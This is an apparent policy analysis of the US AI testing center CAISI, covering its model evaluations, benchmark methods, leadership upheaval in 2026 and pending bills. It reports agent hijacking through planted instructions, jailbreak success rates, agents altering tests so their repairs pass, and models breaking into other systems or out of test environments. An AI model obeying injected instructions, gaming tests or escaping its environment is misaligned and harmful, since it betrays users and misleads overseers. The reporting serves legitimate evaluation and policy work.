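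By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. It has published very few of them. In late 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, the center and its British counterpart published the results of joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The model evaluations it has published since becoming CAISI are all of Chinese models, with American models for comparison.

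The best public example of what the agreements can achieve comes from OpenAI. In 2025 the company gave the center early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser and other software for its user. OpenAI reported that the center's staff found two new security flaws in it and could combine them with hidden instructions to the agent to take control of the computer it was using. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. This account comes from the company itself, and developers have little reason to publicize flaws they have not fixed.

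The center also has agreements with organizations that don't develop models, including the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing. Under that agreement, the center helps evaluate models for USAi, a GSA platform that lets federal agencies try out AI tools. A developer whose model does badly could therefore lose some government business, even though the center itself cannot penalize anyone.

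The center also has an agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for working with data that its owner keeps private. Such software could in principle let the center test a model without the developer seeing the test questions or handing over the model.

### DeepSeek's models in 2025

The AI Action Plan directed the center to evaluate advanced Chinese models, and the center published its first large comparison of them with American models on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The staff used 19 benchmarks, including private ones they had built with universities and other agencies.

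The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the report showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind", which is true in some areas but not others. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published that December, lists scores for several of the same models. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects, DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 89.0% and the best American model 90.2%. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, V3.1 scored 40.0% and the best American model 73.5%.

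The center also tested security. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, to divert it from its user's task. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey such instructions as agents based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. In a separate test of jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

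These gaps are large but should be interpreted with care. NIST's announcement gives only the ratio for hijacking, and a twelvefold difference could mean 1% against 12% or 8% against 96%. Results also depend heavily on which attacks the testers use. In a January 2025 blog post, the center's staff described hijacking an agent built on one of Anthropic's models. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack written by red-teamers succeeded 81% of the time. A model can therefore look secure because the testers used attacks that its developer had prepared for.

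The jailbreaking figures have another limit. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained model and run it on their own computers. A determined user can remove such a model's safeguards, so better resistance to jailbreaking would protect more against careless misuse than against a capable attacker. The same is true of gpt-oss, one of the American models in the comparison.

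The center's most disputable measure was how often models repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading ones as the American models did. It later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, with a larger set of questions. That model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. The difference between languages is useful to anyone deploying the model, and the center's assigned tasks include looking for foreign influence in AI systems. But the center published results for only one government's narratives, so they can't show whether American models favor the American government's.

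### DeepSeek V4 and the eight-month gap

The center's evaluation of a later DeepSeek model has more detail on method. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), released on 1 May, concludes that V4 was about eight months behind the best American models. The main scores were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from some of the tasks) |
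| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Expert-level science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Contest mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Contest mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
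| SMT 2025 | Contest mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

To turn such scores into a single number, the center adapted item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together. Each AI model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. The center finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by 10. V4 got 800 points and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

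V4 scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 looked roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

The choice of tests explains much of this disagreement. V4 was 33 to 39 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the first three benchmarks in the table, but at most seven points behind on the last six. DeepSeek might have trained V4 on material resembling well-known public tests. The three mathematics tests are also too easy to separate models this good, since all three models scored above 90% on them.

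The result also depends on how the benchmarks were weighted. The center counted its five subject areas equally, and hacking and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each, so about half the weight across these nine benchmarks fell on the three where V4 did worst. Equal weights are a reasonable default, but a bank worried about hackers would see a larger gap between the models than a mathematician, who would notice almost none.

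The center anticipated some of these objections. It had committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made V4 look bad. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, to rule out a mistake in how it ran the model. It acknowledged that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', and suggested that the likely reasons were its prompts, the software around the model and its limits on computation.

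PortBench is the center's own private test, and by then the center had published only a short description of it, promising a fuller one later. That falls well short of the public testing Taylor wants, but a fully public test would soon end up in training data. The center could partly address his concern by publishing a few sample tasks and the scoring rules.

The center also found that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than the closest American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared costs. Across all seven, V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The center published this seven months after Lutnick had celebrated American dominance, which is some evidence that it reports what it finds.

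### Hacking tests in the summer of 2026

In July the center published two assessments of how well Chinese models could carry out cyberattacks. The first covered GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts its hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop attacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than the American models' safeguards did.

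Britain's institute, UK AISI, tested the same model separately. It also found the model similar to Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, but closer to Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer simulated attacks. UK AISI therefore estimated a lag of four to seven months. Similar results from two governments make the finding more credible, though their institutes work together closely and may share some blind spots.

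The center and the UK AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot's deadline for making it downloadable. The first test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model had to turn each flaw into a working attack, with partial credit for steps along the way. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

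The second test was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps and about 20 computers. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 step 11, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two best models. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is the better guide.

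The institutes disclosed other limits. Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, they ran only some of their usual tests, and they based its overall hacking score on the V8 test alone. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberate way in.

The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. This is the right way to compare what the models can do, but an ordinary criminal would have to get past those safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so it could be more useful to some criminals than a stronger American model that refuses.

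Z.ai released a successor, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. According to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, the center's assessment followed on 17 September and found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. In their own simulated tests, simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

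The delay of about a month is typical. GLM-5.2 had also been available for a month when NIST published its assessment. These reports can help defenders prepare, but they come too late to influence the release, and no one can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### Guidance for other testers, and work on agents

The center also publishes advice on how to test AI. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, open for comment until 31 March 2026, covers ways to test language models and agents without human graders. A companion document on statistics recommends that evaluators choose an explicit statistical model for analyzing their results. For example, an AI model that answers 160 of 200 questions correctly has scored exactly 80% on that test. But if the 200 questions are a random sample from a much larger pool, its score on the whole pool could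 easily be five percentage points higher or lower. Evaluators who don't specify which score they mean can appear to disagree even when their results are consistent.

A third document deals with monitoring AI systems after release, and the draft on uplift followed in November 2026.

Some of the center's guidance comes from problems in its own tests. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* describes how models can cheat when they work as agents. An agent asked to repair a program might change the test that checks the repair. Unless someone reads the record of the agent's actions, the cheating counts as a success and the result overstates the model's ability.

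In early 2026, NIST also announced a standards initiative for AI agents. According to NIST, the initiative aims to ensure that agents can act securely for their users and work with one another. For example, if a traveler's agent books a flight through an airline's agent, the airline needs a reliable way to check that the traveler authorized the purchase. NIST's summary describes goals for future standards, and agreeing on standards usually takes years.

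The center has also worked on what to do when AI systems fail. In May 2026 it presented at a workshop with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented there, cited the AI Action Plan's call to include AI in existing incident response plans. That autumn, only months after the summer's hacking incidents, the center published practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of models.

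### NIST's other AI work

Slides from NIST (2026) show the center alongside the Information Technology Laboratory, a separate part of NIST with its own AI program. The slides list five areas of focus for the center, including the spread of American AI, competition with China and the protection of American AI from adversaries. None mentions testing for dangerous abilities, although the center does a good deal of it.

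The AI Technology Evaluation, a platform NIST launched in July 2026, appears to belong to NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division rather than the center. The division's program gives researchers a "sequestered testbed", meaning one whose test data stays hidden from them. The center concentrates on the most advanced models and on national security.

NIST is also drafting a general framework for choosing tests to suit a particular use of AI. It invited comments on the draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. A hospital checking an AI system that reads X-rays would probably get more from this framework than from the center's evaluations of hacking.

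The center is helping NIST's security engineers write "control overlays", which are sets of security measures adapted to different kinds of AI systems, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026).

NIST would still test AI if the center closed, but the government would lose the center's agreements with developers or have to move them to another office. The center's specialists in dangerous AI abilities would also be harder to replace than its general advice on benchmarks.

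### Executive Order 14409

Since June 2026 the administration has been building a second testing scheme, in which the center has a much smaller role. The scheme rests on Executive Order 14409, under which NSA uses secret hacking tests to decide which models are "covered". If a developer gives the government early access to a covered model, selected companies called trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, can then use it before its wider release. This would give them time to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

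The order gives NIST only a consulting role. The center says on its page that it leads unclassified evaluations, which suggests that NSA tests models' hacking abilities in secret and the center does most of the rest. But the center's agreements with developers also allow classified testing, and its published evaluations of Chinese models include many tests of hacking. A developer may therefore be unsure which office to deal with first.

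The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework for the tests. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures or when companies would start using it. CBS News (2026) reported that the text was still unpublished on 10 September. A month later, the Federation of American Scientists noted that there was still no public definition of a covered model or criteria for choosing trusted partners. It is unclear whether the White House has released the framework since then.

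The test questions could show an attacker which weaknesses the government knows about, so there is good reason to keep them secret. The case for keeping the rules for choosing partners secret seems weaker, because early access to a powerful model is valuable and a company that didn't get it would want to know why. The federation proposes that NIST publish the criteria after consulting NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. NIST is well suited to this because it has long experience writing public criteria and no stake in which companies qualify.

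The scheme's legal basis is no firmer than the center's. A later president could revoke the order, as Trump revoked Biden's, and S. 3952 would not preserve it.

### Where legal authority would have helped

None of the center's work so far has needed a new law. The clearest effect of its lack of legal authority is that it cannot require developers to give it unreleased models for testing. Neither the 2024 nor the May 2026 announcement of testing agreements includes Meta, one of the three companies whose models hacked other organizations during testing.

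An agreement is also only as useful as the access it gives the center. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements when their models broke into other organizations' systems during testing. The center has no right to supervise a company's tests or to be told about a failure. Developers can use its practices for handling incidents to prepare for one, but only a law could require them to report it. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) describes advanced AI as exposing the limits of current testing and of how the United States governs new risks.

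Other gaps in the record have less to do with the law. The center published results for two unreleased American models in 2024, so it can publish such results when the developer agrees. It may have stopped because of the terms of the newer agreements or because it wants to keep developers cooperative. A power to demand models would not guarantee publication, because Congress could let the center compel a test and still keep the result secret.

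American law would be of little use in evaluating Chinese models. Congress could hardly make Moonshot or Z.ai hand over a model before release, so the center will usually have to wait until the public can use it. More staff and computing power might shorten the month it takes to publish an assessment. In early December, GLM-5.3 was still the latest model evaluation on the center's list. The lack of a statute does not explain this, since the center had published five evaluations of Chinese models in the previous year without one.

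## Would the bill secure the center's independence, money and staff?

S. 3952 would make the center hard to abolish, but it would have prevented very little of what happened to the center in 2026. The administration replaced one director within days, lost the next, paused the center's public reports, renamed it and drew its senior officials toward the White House, though no one tried to abolish it.

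### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the center, but he lasted only four days. The department said it had decided on someone else, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. According to the *Washington Post*, as relayed by MeriTalk, officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized that he had worked for Anthropic. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that the administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year because the company would not let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

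It was reasonable to object that Burns would have overseen tests of a former employer's models. But governments usually handle such conflicts by having the official step aside from particular decisions.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to announce a new director within weeks (*Scoop*, 2026). Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University who had become NIST's director on 30 June, took over as acting head. The center still had no permanent director in November, ABC News reported.

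### The pause in publishing

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. According to Gizmodo's summary, one of these officials was Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director. The instruction came as concern grew that advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work the center was already doing. A month earlier, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department had removed a section of its website about the center's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation.

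Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina, a Republican on the committee that has S. 3952, was among the first in Congress to object. In late June he wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office. His letter, in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), asks them to let the center publish "to the extent possible". Budd argued that open findings help researchers and the people who build benchmarks, and that the reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese software.

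In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick to justify the departures of both directors, the missing web page and the blocked reports. Khanna (2026) wrote that the White House had ousted Fall as well as Burns, which contradicts the department's account of Fall's departure.

The pause was narrower than some of the coverage suggests. The Associated Press wrote in November that the center had stopped publishing its research, but NIST released assessments of two Chinese models in July and another in September, followed by practices for handling incidents and the draft guidance on uplift. It would be hard to tell from the dates alone that there had been a pause. About two and a half months passed between the reports on DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, about half as long as the gap before the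 DeepSeek report, when no one had ordered a pause.

Khanna's main complaint was about the center's evaluations of Chinese models. The AI Action Plan told the center to study whether these models repeat Chinese Communist Party talking points and to publish its evaluations "as appropriate", but he cited reports that its latest assessments left this subject out. The center also kept its tests of unreleased American models private, but that was not new, as it had published none of them since 2024. The main loss may be reports that the center would otherwise have published on models such as Mythos, though outsiders cannot know whether it was preparing any.

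### Closer to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters, which cited the technology news site The Information. The Information did not name the officials. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months earlier, around the time Burns left. If so, Cairncross was already one of its managers when he told it to hold back its reports.

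The Associated Press article of 8 November, on ABC News, describes a looser arrangement. Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about this.

The center has never been independent in law, although the article calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department. Its head answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the secretary of commerce, who answers to the president. The center did have some distance from politics, because NIST is a technical agency that has long published its measurements. Critics fear that if that distance shrinks, the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that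 she hopes such institutions will have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

Critics already have some reason to worry about Cairncross's office. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for records about the voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

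Others think that working closer to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. The case for influence is fairly good. When the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the center seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and its results apparently had little effect. Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a contest among people with access to the president, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary and several business leaders. They would find it easier to consult officials who work nearby than officials at NIST.

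The case that the bill would secure the center's money is weaker, because Congress decides how much the center gets. Congress raised NIST's funding for 2026 after the administration proposed cuts, according to a news article cited in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026).

Britain's AI Security Institute is also close to its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, yet the institute regularly publishes its findings. This suggests that a testing office can have political access and still report publicly. The American center can do the same only if its staff can publish results that Kratsios or Cairncross would rather keep quiet.

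### How the bill would have applied to these events

| Event in 2026 | Relevant rule in S. 3952 | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Burns's removal | None | None |
| Fall's resignation and the long vacancy | None | None |
| Pause in public reports | The director of NIST "may" release aggregated results | None |
| Officials reporting to the White House | The center must be within NIST, and access to confidential material is limited | Some |
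| New name | The statute fixes the name | The legal name could not change without Congress |

The bill doesn't create the post of center director, so it sets no qualifications, fixed term or limits on dismissal for one. Congress could add limits on dismissal, but courts might strike them down, because since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to shield senior officials from removal. A milder rule, such as requiring notice, can also fail. The president must give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons before removing an inspector general, but in January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen without notice. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

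A deadline for filling the post would be less ambitious and probably more useful. Federal law limits how long an acting official can fill most jobs that need Senate confirmation. The center's director does not need Senate confirmation, so Raman could do both jobs indefinitely.

The bill would also have allowed the June pause, since it does not require the center to publish its test results. Congress could require a public summary of each evaluation within, say, 90 days, and let the center move to a classified annex any details that would help an attacker. For American models, that requirement would conflict with the bill's rule that developers decide what is confidential. It would be much simpler to apply to Chinese models that anyone can download, because their developers have given the center nothing in confidence. Congress could start with those models, which would also answer most of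 Khanna's complaint.

The bill's effect on White House control is harder to judge. The Senate text places the center "within the Institute" (NIST), so a president could not lawfully move the whole office into the White House. But the president could still give the secretary of commerce instructions about the center, and NIST could lend the center's staff to White House offices or let them report to those offices informally.

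The confidentiality clause might do more, probably by accident. Read literally, it would keep Kratsios and Cairncross, as well as a government chemist, from seeing anything a developer had labeled confidential. The three officials might lose access too if they left the center's payroll. But the clause would not stop the White House from choosing which models the center tests or asking for its conclusions.

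A statutory name would give the center a little protection. The September order on the term "Super Intelligence" could not override a name set by Congress, but the administration could still use the new name, CAISSI, informally, such as on letterheads. In September 2025 Trump similarly let the Defense Department use "Department of War" as a secondary title, since only Congress could change its legal name.

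Transformer argues that codifying the center would help insulate it from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. A law would make the center harder to abolish, but the events of 2026 give little support to the claim that it would help insulate the center from political influence. Even offices created by Congress can shrink quickly. Congress created the Department of Education in 1979, but in March 2025 the department announced that it would cut nearly half its staff. The Supreme Court let the layoffs go ahead that July while a lawsuit against them continued. The department still exists because closing it would take an act of Congress, but it has far fewer staff.

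The center is much smaller, so an administration could disable it with a handful of transfers. Still, a statute would give Congress a clearer basis for complaint. Today the secretary may run the center as he likes. Under the bill, lawmakers could ask the director of NIST, whom the Senate confirms, why he had not carried out a function that the law required.

### Would the present office become the statutory one?

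The bill would probably secure the center's independence, money and staff, but it does not guarantee them. Congress was more careful when it created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in 2018. It renamed an existing part of the Department of Homeland Security by law and let its head stay on. S. 3952 has no such provision for the center's current employees or its agreements with developers.

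The simplest course would be for Raman to sign a memo designating CAISSI as the center the law requires. The testing agreements would most likely continue, because the center is part of NIST and cannot easily be a separate party to a contract. Developers might want to renegotiate anyway, since the bill would give them stronger confidentiality than they have now.

An administration that wanted to keep model testing under White House control could instead set up a small statutory center that mainly wrote guidance and assessed a few public models a year, and leave the experienced testers in another office.

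This would be hard to challenge in court. Under a 2004 Supreme Court decision, judges can order an agency to take a specific step that the law requires, but they will not supervise how well it runs a program. A judge could perhaps order NIST to establish the center after the 90 days had passed, but someone would first have to show that the delay had harmed them, and it's hard to think who that would be. Congress could avoid most of the problem with one sentence that makes the existing office the statutory center and transfers its staff, records and agreements.

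### Money

Congress provided the center with up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. The center also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects at federal agencies. Transformer therefore puts its funding for the year at about $15 million. When the loan runs out, the center's funding will fall by a third unless Congress makes up the difference, and it may have to use some of its later funding to repay the loan.

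S. 3952 would not fill this gap because it does not authorize a specific amount. One advantage is that the center's authorization would have no ceiling, since under the usual reading of appropriations law, a statute that gives an agency duties also permits Congress to fund them. But supporters would have no authorized figure to cite when they ask for money, and each year's request would start from what the center received the year before.

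In April, House members asked for NIST and center funding for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. Their letter, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, argued that the money would support the AI Action Plan and the administration's other priorities. By July, according to Transformer, the House Appropriations Committee had capped the amount other House committees could authorize for the center at $20 million, and the main House bill on the center uses that figure. The cap applies only in the House, so Young and Cantwell could propose more in the Senate, but the House would have to agree to the same text for the bill to become law.

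The bill would also give the center more to do, and adding duties without more money could leave it with less for testing than it has now. No director would split the budget equally, but $10 million divided among the 17 functions would be about $590,000 each, which might pay for two or three specialists and very little computing.

### The comparison with Britain

Supporters of the center often compare it with Britain's institute, but their figures differ. The Software & Information Industry Association says the British institute has ten times the staff and funding, the Associated Press says it has eight times the budget, and Transformer says it has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The last two funding estimates imply similar British budgets of about $80 million (eight times $10 million) and $90 million (six times $15 million), and they differ mainly in whether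 they count the loan. The claim of ten times the staff looks too high.

| | American center | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Roughly $80 million to $90 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of Britain's | More than three times as many |
| Power to compel testing | None | None |
| Created by statute | No | No |
| Credit for flaws found in Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 | None in the developers' reports | Several flaws |

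If the British institute has about six times the money and three times the people, it can spend about twice as much per employee. That money can go to salaries and computing, which both matter to people who could work at an AI company instead. Doubling the center's appropriation to $20 million would help, but Britain would still spend at least four times as much.

The last row of the table comes from the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their models. Transformer found that in these reports the companies credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American center with none, even though both companies are American and have agreements with the center. This is weak evidence about the quality of the center's testers, because OpenAI credited them in 2025 with finding two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and any more recent findings may be classified,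 or the developers may have agreed to keep them private.

The British institute also publishes more predictably. In July 2026 UK AISI released hacking test results for two Chinese models, explained why it had chosen them, and announced that it would run the same tests on Kimi K3 once people could download it. Outsiders could check whether the promised results appeared. The American center could announce its plans this way without a new law.

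Britain's government created its institute without a statute, just as the Commerce Department created the center. The British institute's size and influence come mainly from steady funding, experienced staff and ministers who want its advice. A statute could make it somewhat easier for the American center to get similar support, because people may be more willing to join an office that the next secretary cannot close. But the center would almost certainly do more testing with $80 million and no statute than with $10 million and a statute.

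### Hiring technical experts

Section 302 would double the number of "critical technical experts" that NIST may employ, from 15 to 30. NIST can hire these people outside the usual civil service rules and pay them more than the normal federal scale allows. This is useful to the center, whose candidates can earn several times a government salary at an AI company.

The section would also extend this hiring authority to 30 December 2035, which may matter more than the higher limit. Congress created the authority in August 2022 for five years, so without an extension it will expire in August 2027 and NIST will lose the 15 places it has.

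The bill would not reserve any of the 30 new places for the center. NIST's director could give them all to experts in other subjects the agency needs, such as computer chips and quantum technology. The bill also would not pay the experts' salaries. If each expert cost $300,000 a year with benefits, 15 more would cost $4.5 million, or 45% of the center's yearly appropriation. The committee could reserve some places for the center, but without a larger budget the center might have to leave them empty.

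Both pay and job insecurity make it harder for the center to attract experts. It has lost some very good people, though it has kept others, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions. An expert considering leaving a company for the center would have noticed that Burns lost his job within days, reportedly because of where he had worked before. Section 302 would let NIST offer such a person a better salary, but no assurance that they wouldn't be treated the same way.

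### Outside fellows

Section 303 would require "temporary fellows", the bill's term for contractors, consultants and other outsiders, to certify that they will not do work reserved for officials. The head of the agency would also have to sign each certificate. In general, a fellow could run tests, gather information and give advice, but could not decide government policy or commit the government to an agreement with a developer.

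The agency would have 30 days to send a copy of each certificate to the White House budget office and to the leaders of both parties on four congressional committees. The inspector general's yearly audit would cover who pays the fellows and whether the agency followed the rules. These checks are a sensible precaution for an office that tests the products of very rich companies. Without them, a developer could pay the salary of a fellow who helps test its model, and the public might never find out.

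The rules do not apply to federal employees, so they would not have affected Burns or Fall. They also do not cover pressure from inside the government. For example, an inspector general would have to report that an AI company was paying one of the center's fellows, but not that a White House official had told the center to drop a finding.

The definition is also too broad. It covers most scientists at the national laboratories, who work for contractors. Read literally, Section 303 would require the secretary of energy to sign a certificate for every laboratory scientist who worked on the bill's testbeds and send copies to eight members of Congress. The secretary could probably delegate the signing, but a test that needed 50 specialists would still require 50 certificates and 400 copies. The committee could exempt employees of the national laboratories, who already work under federal rules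 on conflicts of interest, and keep the certificates for people whose salaries come from AI companies.

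## How do other federal proposals treat the center, and which could still pass?

A House bill to codify the center has advanced further than S. 3952. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) on 18 June 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to none. The official record, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), lists the committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, and a Democrat, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, among the first sponsors.

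Other proposals from the past year or so go well beyond voluntary testing. One would turn the center into something close to a regulator, and others would give the work to someone else.

### The House bill

The House Science Committee voted on its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a replacement text for the bill, with three additions. The text would name the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which keeps the initials CAISI. The secretary of commerce would have 60 days to establish the center within NIST and three months to appoint a director, a post that S. 3952 does not create.

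The director would have six main duties, and could add anything else the center's work required:

- improve the security of advanced AI systems against attacks such as jailbreaking, tampering and hidden instructions
- set up a process for voluntary agreements with developers on classified or unclassified tests
- evaluate American systems and those of foreign adversaries
- help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards
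- find out whether companies adopt those standards, and what stops them
- compare American and foreign progress in AI

The center already does most of this. The proposal omits the Senate bill's odder tasks, such as listing occupations that need AI training, so a director could spend nearly the whole budget on testing and security.

The House bill also omits the Senate bill's limit on who in the government may see a developer's material. Whatever a developer shared would be exempt from public records requests, and the director could publish it only with the developer's consent. Other agencies could still see it, and the director would have to consult the Departments of Energy and Defense and the intelligence agencies. So a government chemist from outside NIST could keep helping with tests.

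The director "may" publish the center's evaluations but would not have to, so the bill would have allowed the pause of June 2026. The center's publications would follow the internal review procedures of NIST's laboratories where practicable, which might have helped a little, because staff could have cited those procedures when an official outside NIST wanted to hold back a report. The director would also take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This would give the center some of the influence that comes from being close to the president, while keeping its staff at NIST.

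The bill's most worrying clause would bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information that a developer had given the center to regulate the developer's related activities. For example, if a developer gave the center a log showing that its model had broken out of a test environment, a regulator who learned of the incident only from that log could not act on it. The clause closely resembles the ban in the 2024 House bill that alarmed the Future of Life Institute. S. 3952 has no similar clause.

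### Twenty million dollars and fifteen experts

H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year, twice the center's current appropriation, for fiscal 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in total. The bill would expire five years after enactment. If it became law in December 2026, the center's legal basis would end in December 2031, about nine months before the funding authorization ended.

Almost everyone who spoke about the money at the committee meeting said it was too little. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, which would have given the center slightly more funding than its British counterpart. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that no one could yet know exactly how much the center needed and that this would be clearer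 when the bill was ready for the House floor.

In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin said the funding should perhaps be higher than the amendments proposed, but he also wanted to avoid harming the bill's chances. House appropriators had capped what other committees could authorize for the center at $20 million, which probably explains his caution.

According to the House Science Committee, Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, withdrew an amendment on appropriations and "reimbursement of loans". The quoted phrase presumably refers to the center's loan from the Technology Modernization Fund.

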